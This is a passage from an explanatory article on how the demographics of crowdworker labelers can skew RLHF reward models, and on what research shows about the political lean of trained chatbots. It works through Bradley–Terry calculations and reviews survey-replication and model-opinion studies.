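Liu and colleagues write that this training usually assumes each label is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. If the pool is skewed, each label is a draw from the pool's preferences instead. Collecting more labels from the same workers only brings the model closer to 0.32. Testing the model on labels the developer held back won't reveal the error if the same workers made them.

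In practice, a reward model rarely has enough labels on one pair to calculate that pair's log-odds separately. It learns from patterns across thousands of pairs, so it could extend a political lean to questions that nobody labeled, or average the lean out if it differs in direction between questions.

Training the chatbot can then turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in behavior. In the idealized form of RLHF, training multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives A rather than B by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from its starting point. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, a chatbot trained on the workers' scores gives A 58.0% of the time, matching the workers' split. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives A 96% of the time, whereas one trained on the population's scores would give A 27% of the time.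 Actual training only approximates this formula, but weaker penalties still push a chatbot further toward whichever answer scores higher.

### Throwing away disagreement

A developer may drop every pair on which labelers split, because some disagreement comes from careless labeling. Keeping only the unanimous choices of three people triples the log-odds that A is preferred. If each labeler picks A with probability $m$, the odds of three votes for A rather than three for B are $(m/(1-m))^3$. On the minimum wage, A would win 72.4% of the unanimous worker panels and 42.7% of the unanimous panels from the population. A would therefore score 0.97 higher than B with the workers' labels and 0.29 lower with the population's.

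The filter also removes pairs on contested subjects much more often than pairs on uncontested ones. All three workers would agree on about 27% of minimum wage pairs, but on 73% of pairs where 90% of people prefer the same response. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds would end up with nearly three uncontested pairs for every contested one, and the remaining contested pairs would lean more heavily toward the workers' majority than before filtering.

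Recording only the majority's choice also discards the split among labelers, which the developer could have used to estimate how strongly the population favors A. A two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. Even one label per pair can hide disagreement, because Bradley–Terry gives each response a single score for everybody. With the invented rates, a model fitted to Democrats alone would give a score difference of 0.85, and one fitted to Republicans alone would give −1.39. The two parties have clear and opposite preferences, but the population's difference of −0.10 suggests that people hardly care which answer they get.

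A developer who keeps every individual label and each labeler's party can recover these group scores, calculate the result under any party mix, or have the chatbot present both positions. None of this is possible if the dataset keeps only the winning response.

### When workers differ from others in their party

All of these calculations assume that a Democratic worker chooses as other Democrats would. The unexplained gaps in the comparisons of workers with national samples suggest that this can fail. If workers in group $g$ prefer A at a rate of $m_g + d_g$, where $d_g$ is their departure from the rest of the group, the error becomes

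$$\text{pool rate} - \text{population rate} = \sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,m_g + \sum_g q_g d_g$$

Matching party shares makes every $q_g$ equal to $p_g$, which removes the first sum but leaves the second. The table shows the result for the minimum-wage answers under three invented assumptions, and the correct figure is 47.6% under each.

| How workers compare with others in their party | Rate with the workers' party mix | Rate after matching party shares |
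|---|---|---|
| They choose the same way | 58.0% | 47.6% |
| They are 5 points more likely to choose A | 63.0% | 52.6% |
| They are 10 points less likely to choose A | 48.0% | 37.6% |

If workers are 5 points more likely to choose A, matching party shares removes about two-thirds of the error, but the majority is still wrong. If they are 10 points less likely, the two errors nearly cancel before matching, so matching makes the result much worse. Similarly, in the Prolific comparison, weighting to the census widened the gap in how threatening people thought AI was.

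Party quotas are still worth using when the developer knows nothing about $d_g$, but the developer can't tell from the party mix of the finished sample how well the quotas worked.

### Experiments repeated on workers and national samples

Social scientists use Mechanical Turk despite its skews because, in repeated comparisons, experiments there have tended to give the same results as experiments on national samples. In a typical survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a question or message, then measure the difference between the groups' average answers, called the treatment effect. If workers react to messages as the public does, a developer might hope that they also judge responses as the public does.

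Berinsky and colleagues repeated three experiments on Mechanical Turk, including the two on welfare wording and risky choices that Stagnaro and colleagues later ran on nine samples. The welfare experiment compared the terms "welfare" and "assistance to the poor", which policy experts treat as the same thing. Among 329 workers, the second wording raised the share who said the government spent too little by 38 percentage points, compared with 44 points in the 2010 General Social Survey. In the risk experiment, 74% of workers chose the safe response to a disease outbreak when the wording emphasized lives saved, and 38% did when it emphasized deaths. The figures were 72% and 22% in the original experiment, which used students.

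The remaining experiment originally used a national probability sample of about 750 people. It tested how describing deaths rather than lives saved affects choices, and whether people who generally accept risks choose the risky program more often. Both relationships appeared again among 699 workers, and none of the estimates differed significantly from the originals.

Three successes could be luck, but larger collections of experiments show similar results. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (Coppock, 2019) reports that Mullinix and colleagues (2015) repeated 20 experiments and found a correlation of 0.75 between the effects on Mechanical Turk and those in national probability samples. Coppock also repeated 12 political experiments on subjects such as gun control, immigration and the death penalty. The original samples were mostly national, though one covered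 Kansas and another the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. The correlation across 40 pairs of estimated effects was 0.85.

Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original studies, 18 were also significant among the workers, all in the same direction as in the original studies. Eleven of the 15 originally nonsignificant effects remained nonsignificant, so the results matched for 29 of the 40 effects (72.5%).

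For three of the experiments, Coppock recruited new national samples at about the same time as the workers. The effects among workers correlated at 0.96 with those in the new samples, while the effects in the new and original national samples correlated at 0.85. With only ten effects, the difference between these correlations could be chance, but it suggests that the years between studies mattered at least as much as the use of Mechanical Turk. The choice of experiments probably also improved the agreement between samples. Coppock chose studies with available data and fairly precise estimates, and several had passed expert review before anyone collected data.

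*Testing the Waters* (Snowberg and Yariv, 2021) extends the evidence from political messages to economic behavior by comparing university students, a representative sample of Americans and Mechanical Turk workers. The samples differed in how common some behaviors were, but correlations between behaviors were similar across all three. Students' behavior marked the outer bounds of the other groups' behavior, and the non-students' choices were noisier.

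### Why the effects agree

Treatment effects can match across very different samples if a message changes everyone's answer by about the same amount, because the share of liberals or graduates in a sample then doesn't matter. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, tested this explanation on 27 pairs of studies from the two larger collections, with 101,745 individual responses. They divided the participants by age, education, sex, ideology, party and race, and estimated each experiment's effect within each group.

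The same group's effects differed significantly between the original and Mechanical Turk versions in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). Chance would produce about 20, so some real differences exist, but no group had significant effects in opposite directions in the two versions. Conservatives' effects matched less closely than those of most groups. Within an experiment, the groups' effects clustered around the overall average, and the groups that responded most in the original were usually not those that responded most on Mechanical Turk. Coppock and colleagues concluded that effects agreed across samples mainly because they varied little from person to person.

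Coppock's 2019 article tested whether effects varied across people, without dividing them by known traits, and seldom found variation, but the test was weak. Coppock's *Errata* later corrected the test's estimated sensitivity. With 500 people in each experimental group, the test would detect variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 about 61% of the time, and variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 only 15% of the time. The correction does not change the correlation of 0.85.

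The agreement is also weaker when researchers expect a message to affect groups differently. Coppock calculates a correlation of 0.41 from experiments by Krupnikov and Levine (2014), who compared Mechanical Turk with an online panel from the polling company YouGov. This case is more worrying for a developer because a skewed pool distorts labels only where groups respond differently.

### Whether a preference label is an effect or an opinion

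Two samples can show the same treatment effect, or the same gap between liberals and conservatives, and still differ in their average opinions. If workers' answers average $b$ higher than the public's under both versions of a question, subtracting one version's average from the other's removes $b$ and leaves the correct effect.

The welfare experiment shows this with real figures.

| Says the government spends too little on | Workers, 2010 | General Social Survey, 2010 | Difference |
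|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 17% | 24% | −7 points |
| Assistance to the poor | 55% | 68% | −13 points |
| Effect of the wording | 38 points | 44 points | −6 points |

Wording mattered a great deal in both samples, but the workers were 13 points less likely to want more spending on aid to the poor, even though they leaned left overall. Part of this gap may be because the General Social Survey used face-to-face interviews.

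High correlations can't rule out such differences. Adding 10 points to every worker's answer would not change any treatment effect, and halving every effect would not change the effects' correlation with the national ones.

A choice between two responses resembles an experiment in one way. Someone who likes everything a chatbot writes will be generous to both responses, and comparing them removes that generosity, just as subtraction removes $b$. Pairwise labels therefore avoid a problem with scores out of ten, where groups may use the scale differently.

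But the comparison doesn't remove differences in which response people prefer. Suppose an argument for a higher minimum wage raises support from 80% to 85% among Democrats and from 30% to 35% among Republicans. The effect is 5 points in any mix of the two, so a crowd sample would measure it correctly. Most Republicans would still oppose the increase and would presumably prefer a response that agreed with them. Choosing between responses A and B also expresses an opinion, so the share of people who choose A depends on who is asked.

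The experimental evidence is more useful for measuring the effect of changing one feature of a response. Suppose that adding a source raises a response's chance of winning from 60% to 70% among Democrats and from 30% to 40% among Republicans. With the 2013 party shares, its overall chance rises from 52.8% to 62.8% among workers and from 46.5% to 56.5% in the population. The workers' labels give the correct 10-point effect, but they wrongly show the original response winning more than half the time. The estimate of the effect could also be wrong if only Democrats trusted the source.

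### Which prompts are exposed

For factual prompts with a known answer, the population's preference is usually the wrong target. If most people believe that a US senator's term lasts four years, a developer still wants the chatbot to say six. A surplus of well-informed labelers may improve the data for such prompts. Berinsky and colleagues asked workers six questions about American government. The workers answered 71.3% correctly on average, compared with 63.5% in an online panel recruited by telephone. They didn't appear to be looking up answers, since they did no better than chance on two much harder questions.

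Even informed workers judge some facts poorly. When asked the length of a Senate term, 45% of them picked the correct answer from four options, compared with about 38% of the panel. If those who didn't know guessed at random, about 27% of the workers knew the answer. On the same assumption, around 63% of the workers would choose a correct response over an incorrect one, compared with 58% of the panel. Checking such answers against a reference would help a developer far more than adjusting the labelers' demographics. Facts that divide the parties, such as the causes of climate change, are harder to handle because labelers may choose the response that fits their politics.

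Stylistic prompts rarely have a correct answer, and labelers' preferences on them probably depend less on party than on age, education or experience with chatbots. The skew in experience on Prolific was large enough that it could reverse a majority preference. If 60% of people who have talked with an AI preferred a short answer to a long one, compared with 40% of people who haven't, the short answer would win 52.8% of the time with Prolific's 2024 mix of the two groups and 45.8% with the mix in the Ipsos sample. Mechanical Turk workers also scored higher than the public on a scale of how much people enjoy effortful thinking (0.625 compared with 0.559, out of 1), so they might have liked detailed explanations more than most people do.

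A small stylistic error can affect far more of a chatbot's output than a large political one, because almost every response has a length, a tone and a layout. The stylistic error is also easier to correct, since users can ask for a shorter answer and the developer can test different styles with its actual users.

A skewed pool affects labels most on value-laden prompts, where the skew is large and people disagree strongly. These prompts include questions about politics and requests for advice on marriage, raising children or death, where religion may matter more than party. Suppose someone asks how to cope with grief, and response A suggests prayer. If 70% of people who attend religious services prefer A and 30% of others do, A would be chosen 52.0% of the time in the 2012 benchmark and 41.8% among the 2013 workers. Party quotas might do little to correct this, because adjusting for demographics,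 ideology and party barely reduced the shortage of people who attend services among the workers.

Written instructions to prefer a balanced answer, whatever the labeler's own view, can reduce the effect of a skewed pool because the groups then disagree less. Labelers may still differ about what counts as balanced. The effect also depends on the responses being compared. Two neutral summaries of the abortion debate might divide the parties less than two jokes about a politician.

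An average over a whole dataset can hide errors on value-laden prompts. If 5% of the pairs resembled the minimum-wage example and the parties agreed on the rest, the average error would be only about half a percentage point. To find these errors, a developer would have to analyze the value-laden pairs separately and compare the workers' choices with those of people recruited another way.

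## Whether trained models show the workers' opinions

Some tuned models answer political questions much as liberal, educated, nonreligious Americans would, and surveys have found that crowdworkers are often liberal, educated and nonreligious. Changing who rates the responses changes a model somewhat, but nobody has shown that labelers' opinions caused the political lean of any well-known chatbot.

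### Other possible causes

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and a political lean could enter at any of them.

- A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and other writing. It can absorb opinions from this pretraining text before any labeler sees its answers.
- People often write demonstrations, which are sample answers for the model to imitate, before anyone compares responses.
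- Written instructions tell labelers what to prefer. If they favor inclusive language, conservative and liberal labelers may both choose the response that sounds more liberal.
- Developers also decide which prompts to use, whom to hire, how to settle disagreements and how hard to optimize.
- The test may make a model look closer to one group than another for reasons unrelated to its opinions.

A researcher would have to rule out all of these other explanations before attributing a model's opinions to its labelers, and showing that the model resembles its labelers does not rule out any of them.

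### Model answers and US survey groups

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023), an influential early study, compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans, such as Republicans or people over 65. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters with the distribution of answers in each group.

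The similarity score for one question is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of answer options, and $W$ is how many steps along the answer scale the average answer would have to move to turn one spread into the other. The researchers averaged this over all questions. A score of 1 means identical spreads, and 0 means that the model and the group are always at opposite ends of the scale. On a question with four options, moving 9% of a group's answers by one step changes the score by at most 0.03.

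The table compares davinci, a base model trained only on text, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback. Both models are many generations old. The last two columns come from a check in which the researchers shuffled the order of the answer options.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | davinci, shuffled | text-davinci-003, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.810 | 0.664 |
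| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.703 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.811 | 0.674 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| Atheist | 0.759 | 0.713 | 0.772 | 0.705 |
| Republican | 0.769 | 0.679 | 0.787 | 0.656 |
| Democrat | 0.781 | 0.718 | 0.784 | 0.703 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.810 | 0.690 |
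| Aged 65 or older | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.779 | 0.673 |

The base model, davinci, was closer to people without a diploma than to postgraduates, while the tuned model was closer to postgraduates. Income and religion show the same reversal. The result for party is less clear, because davinci was already closer to Democrats with the options in their original order, and only barely closer to Republicans when the researchers shuffled them. But the tuned model was closer to Democrats by a much larger margin, 0.039 or 0.047 depending on the order.

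Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups whose opinions were closest to the answers of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT labelers, most of whom were young graduates. But they said they couldn't conclude that their method had recovered the labelers' opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the workforce behind its commercial models.

Some of their own figures weaken the labeler explanation further. The tuned model was less similar than the base model to every group in the table, though the drop was smaller for some groups than for others. Even for postgraduates, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.716. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people in any group disagree. For example, it assigned a probability above 99% to approving of Joe Biden, which exaggerates Democratic opinion.

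The labelers' opinions are an especially poor explanation for the age differences. Santurkar and colleagues link the models' low similarity to people over 65 to the near-absence of that group among the labelers. But davinci, which had no labelers, already scored 0.025 lower for that group than for young adults. In the tuned model, the gap was only 0.002. With shuffled options, it fell from 0.031 in davinci to 0.017 in the tuned model. If young labelers had passed on their generation's views, the gap should have grown.

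The comparison also involves more than one change. Santurkar and colleagues list text-davinci-002, the immediate predecessor of text-davinci-003, as a model tuned on human-written demonstrations. It was already closer to postgraduates than to people without a diploma (0.766 against 0.750), and closer to Democrats than to Republicans (0.762 against 0.742). If that description is complete, the reversal appeared before any training on preference labels. Text-davinci-002 was also built on code-davinci-002, not davinci, so its pretraining may have been different too. Labelers could still have influenced the model by writing the demonstrations, but recruiting different people to compare responses would not have changed that influence.

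### How the test can create a reversal

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. The order and labels of the options strongly affected the answers, and some models favored whichever option was labeled A. When the researchers randomized the order to correct for this, the models' answers moved toward an even split across the options. The models therefore seemed to best represent whichever group's answers were closest to an even split.

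An invented example shows how this could produce a reversal like the one in education. Suppose one group's answers to a four-option question split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, and another group's split 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. The first option is the most popular in both groups.

| Model | Similarity to the evenly split group | Similarity to the more united group |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each option 25% | 0.95 | 0.73 |
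| Gives the first option 100% | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Suppose two groups of people most often give the same answer to a question, but one group is almost evenly split and the other is more united. A model that answers at random would resemble the split group. If tuning then made the model certain of the most common answer, it would resemble the more united group, even though it had only become more confident in an answer both groups favor.

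The base models' scores fit this account. The smallest, ada (350 million parameters), scored 0.835 for people without a diploma, higher than davinci (175 billion). Near-random answering is a simpler explanation than a better grasp of those people's opinions, which seems unlikely in the weaker model.

Confidence alone can't explain all of the tuned model's answers, since its near-certain approval of Biden favors one party. But a multiple-choice answer may not predict what a chatbot writes in conversation. Text-davinci-003 declined to answer only about 2% of these questions, whereas a chatbot might describe both positions when a user asks about abortion. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the lean would appear in ordinary dialogue.

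### Opinions in the pretraining text

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), Xu, Santosh and colleagues looked for the source of models' opinions in their training text. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, guns and voting rights. For each case, a survey of at least 1,500 people had recorded whether the public, Democrats and Republicans agreed with the court. They collected 30 answers per case from each of eight tuned models. They then searched five public text collections for documents about the cases and had another model rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision.

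The study's best evidence concerns OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the researchers could search the collection its developers used for pretraining. Across the 32 cases, the leanings of two tuned versions of OLMo correlated with those of the collection at 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with the opinions of any surveyed group.

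Xu and colleagues also checked OLMo against two datasets from the later stages of training and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence that labelers have no effect. Only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in the first dataset, a collection of instructions and answers, and only 10 had them in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset. With 10 cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed one as strong as those for pretraining. In addition, UltraFeedback's judgments came from a language model rather than crowd workers.

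*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) provides firmer evidence because it reports an experiment. The researchers trained reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, starting some from Meta's Llama models and others from Google's Gemma. The reward models still had systematically different values. The labels were the same, so the differences must have come from the base models. Labelers could still have shifted all the reward models in the same direction, which comparing Llama and Gemma wouldn't reveal.

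### Political lean in reward models

Reward models are a better place to look for labelers' influence than finished chatbots, because they learn directly from the labels. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, as one would expect if liberal labelers had shaped them.

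The researchers then trained their own reward models on factual data to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets, covering science, encyclopedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday facts, and three sizes of the base model Pythia. They removed the little political content they found. Even so, the reward models scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. These models had never learned from anyone's preferences between chatbot responses, so a surplus of liberal labelers can't explain their lean.

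Fulay and colleagues did not find what caused the left lean. They used a simple model of three-word sequences to test whether false statements and right-leaning ones happened to share phrases. Shared phrases could explain the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other datasets. Larger models usually leaned further left than smaller ones trained on the same data, which suggests that something learned in pretraining contributes. A model might, for instance, have learned to associate scientific accuracy with one side of the climate debate. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labor unions, but on taxes the models preferred the right-leaning statements.

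The test could also account for some of the measured left lean. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was tuned on human feedback, wrote the political statements and may have phrased the left-leaning ones better. The factual experiment shows that a reward model can lean left without labelers, so the lean of the three public models doesn't prove that their labelers caused it. Labelers may still have an effect, which the experiment doesn't rule out.

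*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found a very different pattern using Pew's survey questions. Elle had seven public reward models score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of American groups. The models best matched people from the South with little formal education, and they also matched people earning less than $30,000 comparatively well. If the models simply reflected their labelers' opinions, the results should be the opposite, since graduates are overrepresented among crowdworkers.

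However, these are almost exactly the groups that Santurkar and colleagues' base models matched best. The near-random answering that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues described could again be the reason, because a reward model that scores all the options similarly yields a nearly even split. Elle tested UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, as did Fulay and colleagues, so much the same models can appear to share the opinions of liberals or of less-educated Southerners, depending on the test.

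### Training on equal numbers of liberals and conservatives

If a surplus of liberal labelers caused the lean, balancing the training data should reduce it. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a relevant experiment, although it measures how well models predict people's choices rather than the opinions the models express. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 people used a website to choose between pairs of policy proposals from the programs of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices, each much like a preference label.

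Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants, along with details such as their age, education and politics, then had the models predict the other half's choices. The best model predicted about 77% of them correctly. All six predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives'. The work first appeared in 2024, so the models are old.

The advantage for liberals remained when Gudiño-Rosero retrained the models on equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, so the larger number of liberals in the original sample can't fully explain it. The models may have learned more about liberal opinion from their pretraining text. Liberals in this sample may also have agreed with one another more, which would make them easier for any method to predict.

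So a developer who buys equal numbers of labels from two groups may still get a reward model that is less accurate for one of them. The developer would have to measure accuracy separately for each group.

### Changing only the labelers

An experiment could isolate the labelers' influence. Two pools of labelers, such as platform workers and a probability sample of the public, would follow the same written instructions to label the same pair of responses for each prompt. A developer would then train two copies of one base model with the same settings, each on one pool's labels, and ask both models political questions in open conversation and in a questionnaire.

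Two training runs never produce quite the same model, so the developer would also need to train models on random halves of a single pool. If the models from different pools differed much more than the models from the two halves, the choice of pool would explain the extra difference. If the labelers answered the questionnaire too, the developer could check whether each model had moved toward its own labelers. The developer could then repeat the experiment with stricter instructions to measure how far instructions can override the labelers' views.

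Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, come closest to testing whether trained models show the workers' opinions. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and other qualities. The responses came from a shared set of 1,761 about gender-related subjects. The researchers trained separate versions of seven models on each group's ratings, comparing liberals with conservatives, women with men, and White with Black participants. They used equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. Another language model then scored the trained models' outputs.

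Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Women's ratings produced models about 3.5 points less toxic than men's did. Conservatives had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberals had, yet their ratings produced the less emotionally aware models, so the models didn't simply copy their raters' average judgment. Stricter raters may have distinguished more sharply between good and bad responses.

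A realistic skew would probably have a much smaller effect, because this experiment compared all-liberal and all-conservative pools. Among Mechanical Turk workers in 2013 who belonged to a major party, Democrats were overrepresented by about 21 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the skew and party stands in for ideology, a skew of that size would change emotional awareness by about 1 point. The handling of disagreement made more difference than the raters' sex. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points and training on the majority's rating reduced it by 16, a gap more than twice the one between women's and men's ratings.

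The experiment was not ideal. Each person rated only five responses, and each response had about three raters, so liberals and conservatives often rated different responses. Participants also rated responses one at a time instead of choosing between two. Most importantly, Ali and colleagues measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not political opinions, so their results don't show whether models trained on conservatives' ratings would have answered a question about abortion differently.

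Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, compared Llama models trained on labels from two pools of raters. The labels came from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from many countries rated AI responses to their own prompts. They trained one set of models on the labels of all 1,394 raters, and another on those of a panel of 145 chosen to match American adults on seven traits, including education and religion. They then asked both sets questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write. For the largest model, an AI judge preferred the answers of the version trained on the panel 62% of the time.

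Demographics may not explain the difference between the panel and full-pool versions. Each rater had written their own prompts, so changing the raters also changed the subjects in the training data. The panel version gave every rater equal influence, while the full-pool version gave more to people who had supplied more labels. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States. Sana and colleagues also trained a version that kept all the data and gave more weight to raters from scarce groups. This had a much smaller effect, and the model won 52% of comparisons with the full-pool version. They did not balance the panel by political party or measure political lean.

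*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trained a separate model on the opinions of each of 13 demographic groups. The training pairs came from survey answers, with the group's most common answer always marked as the preferred one. This method can show whether a model can learn a group's opinions from preference data, but not whether those opinions come through when members of the group compare ordinary chatbot responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics.

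No one appears to have published the full experiment with political opinions as the outcome. Outside researchers could run it with an open base model, though recruiting a probability sample to label thousands of pairs would be expensive. They couldn't run it on the leading commercial chatbots, because the companies don't release the untuned versions or the labels. The companies could run a cheaper version by retraining a model on different subsets of their existing labels, if they recorded their labelers' politics and had people from both parties judge the same pairs.
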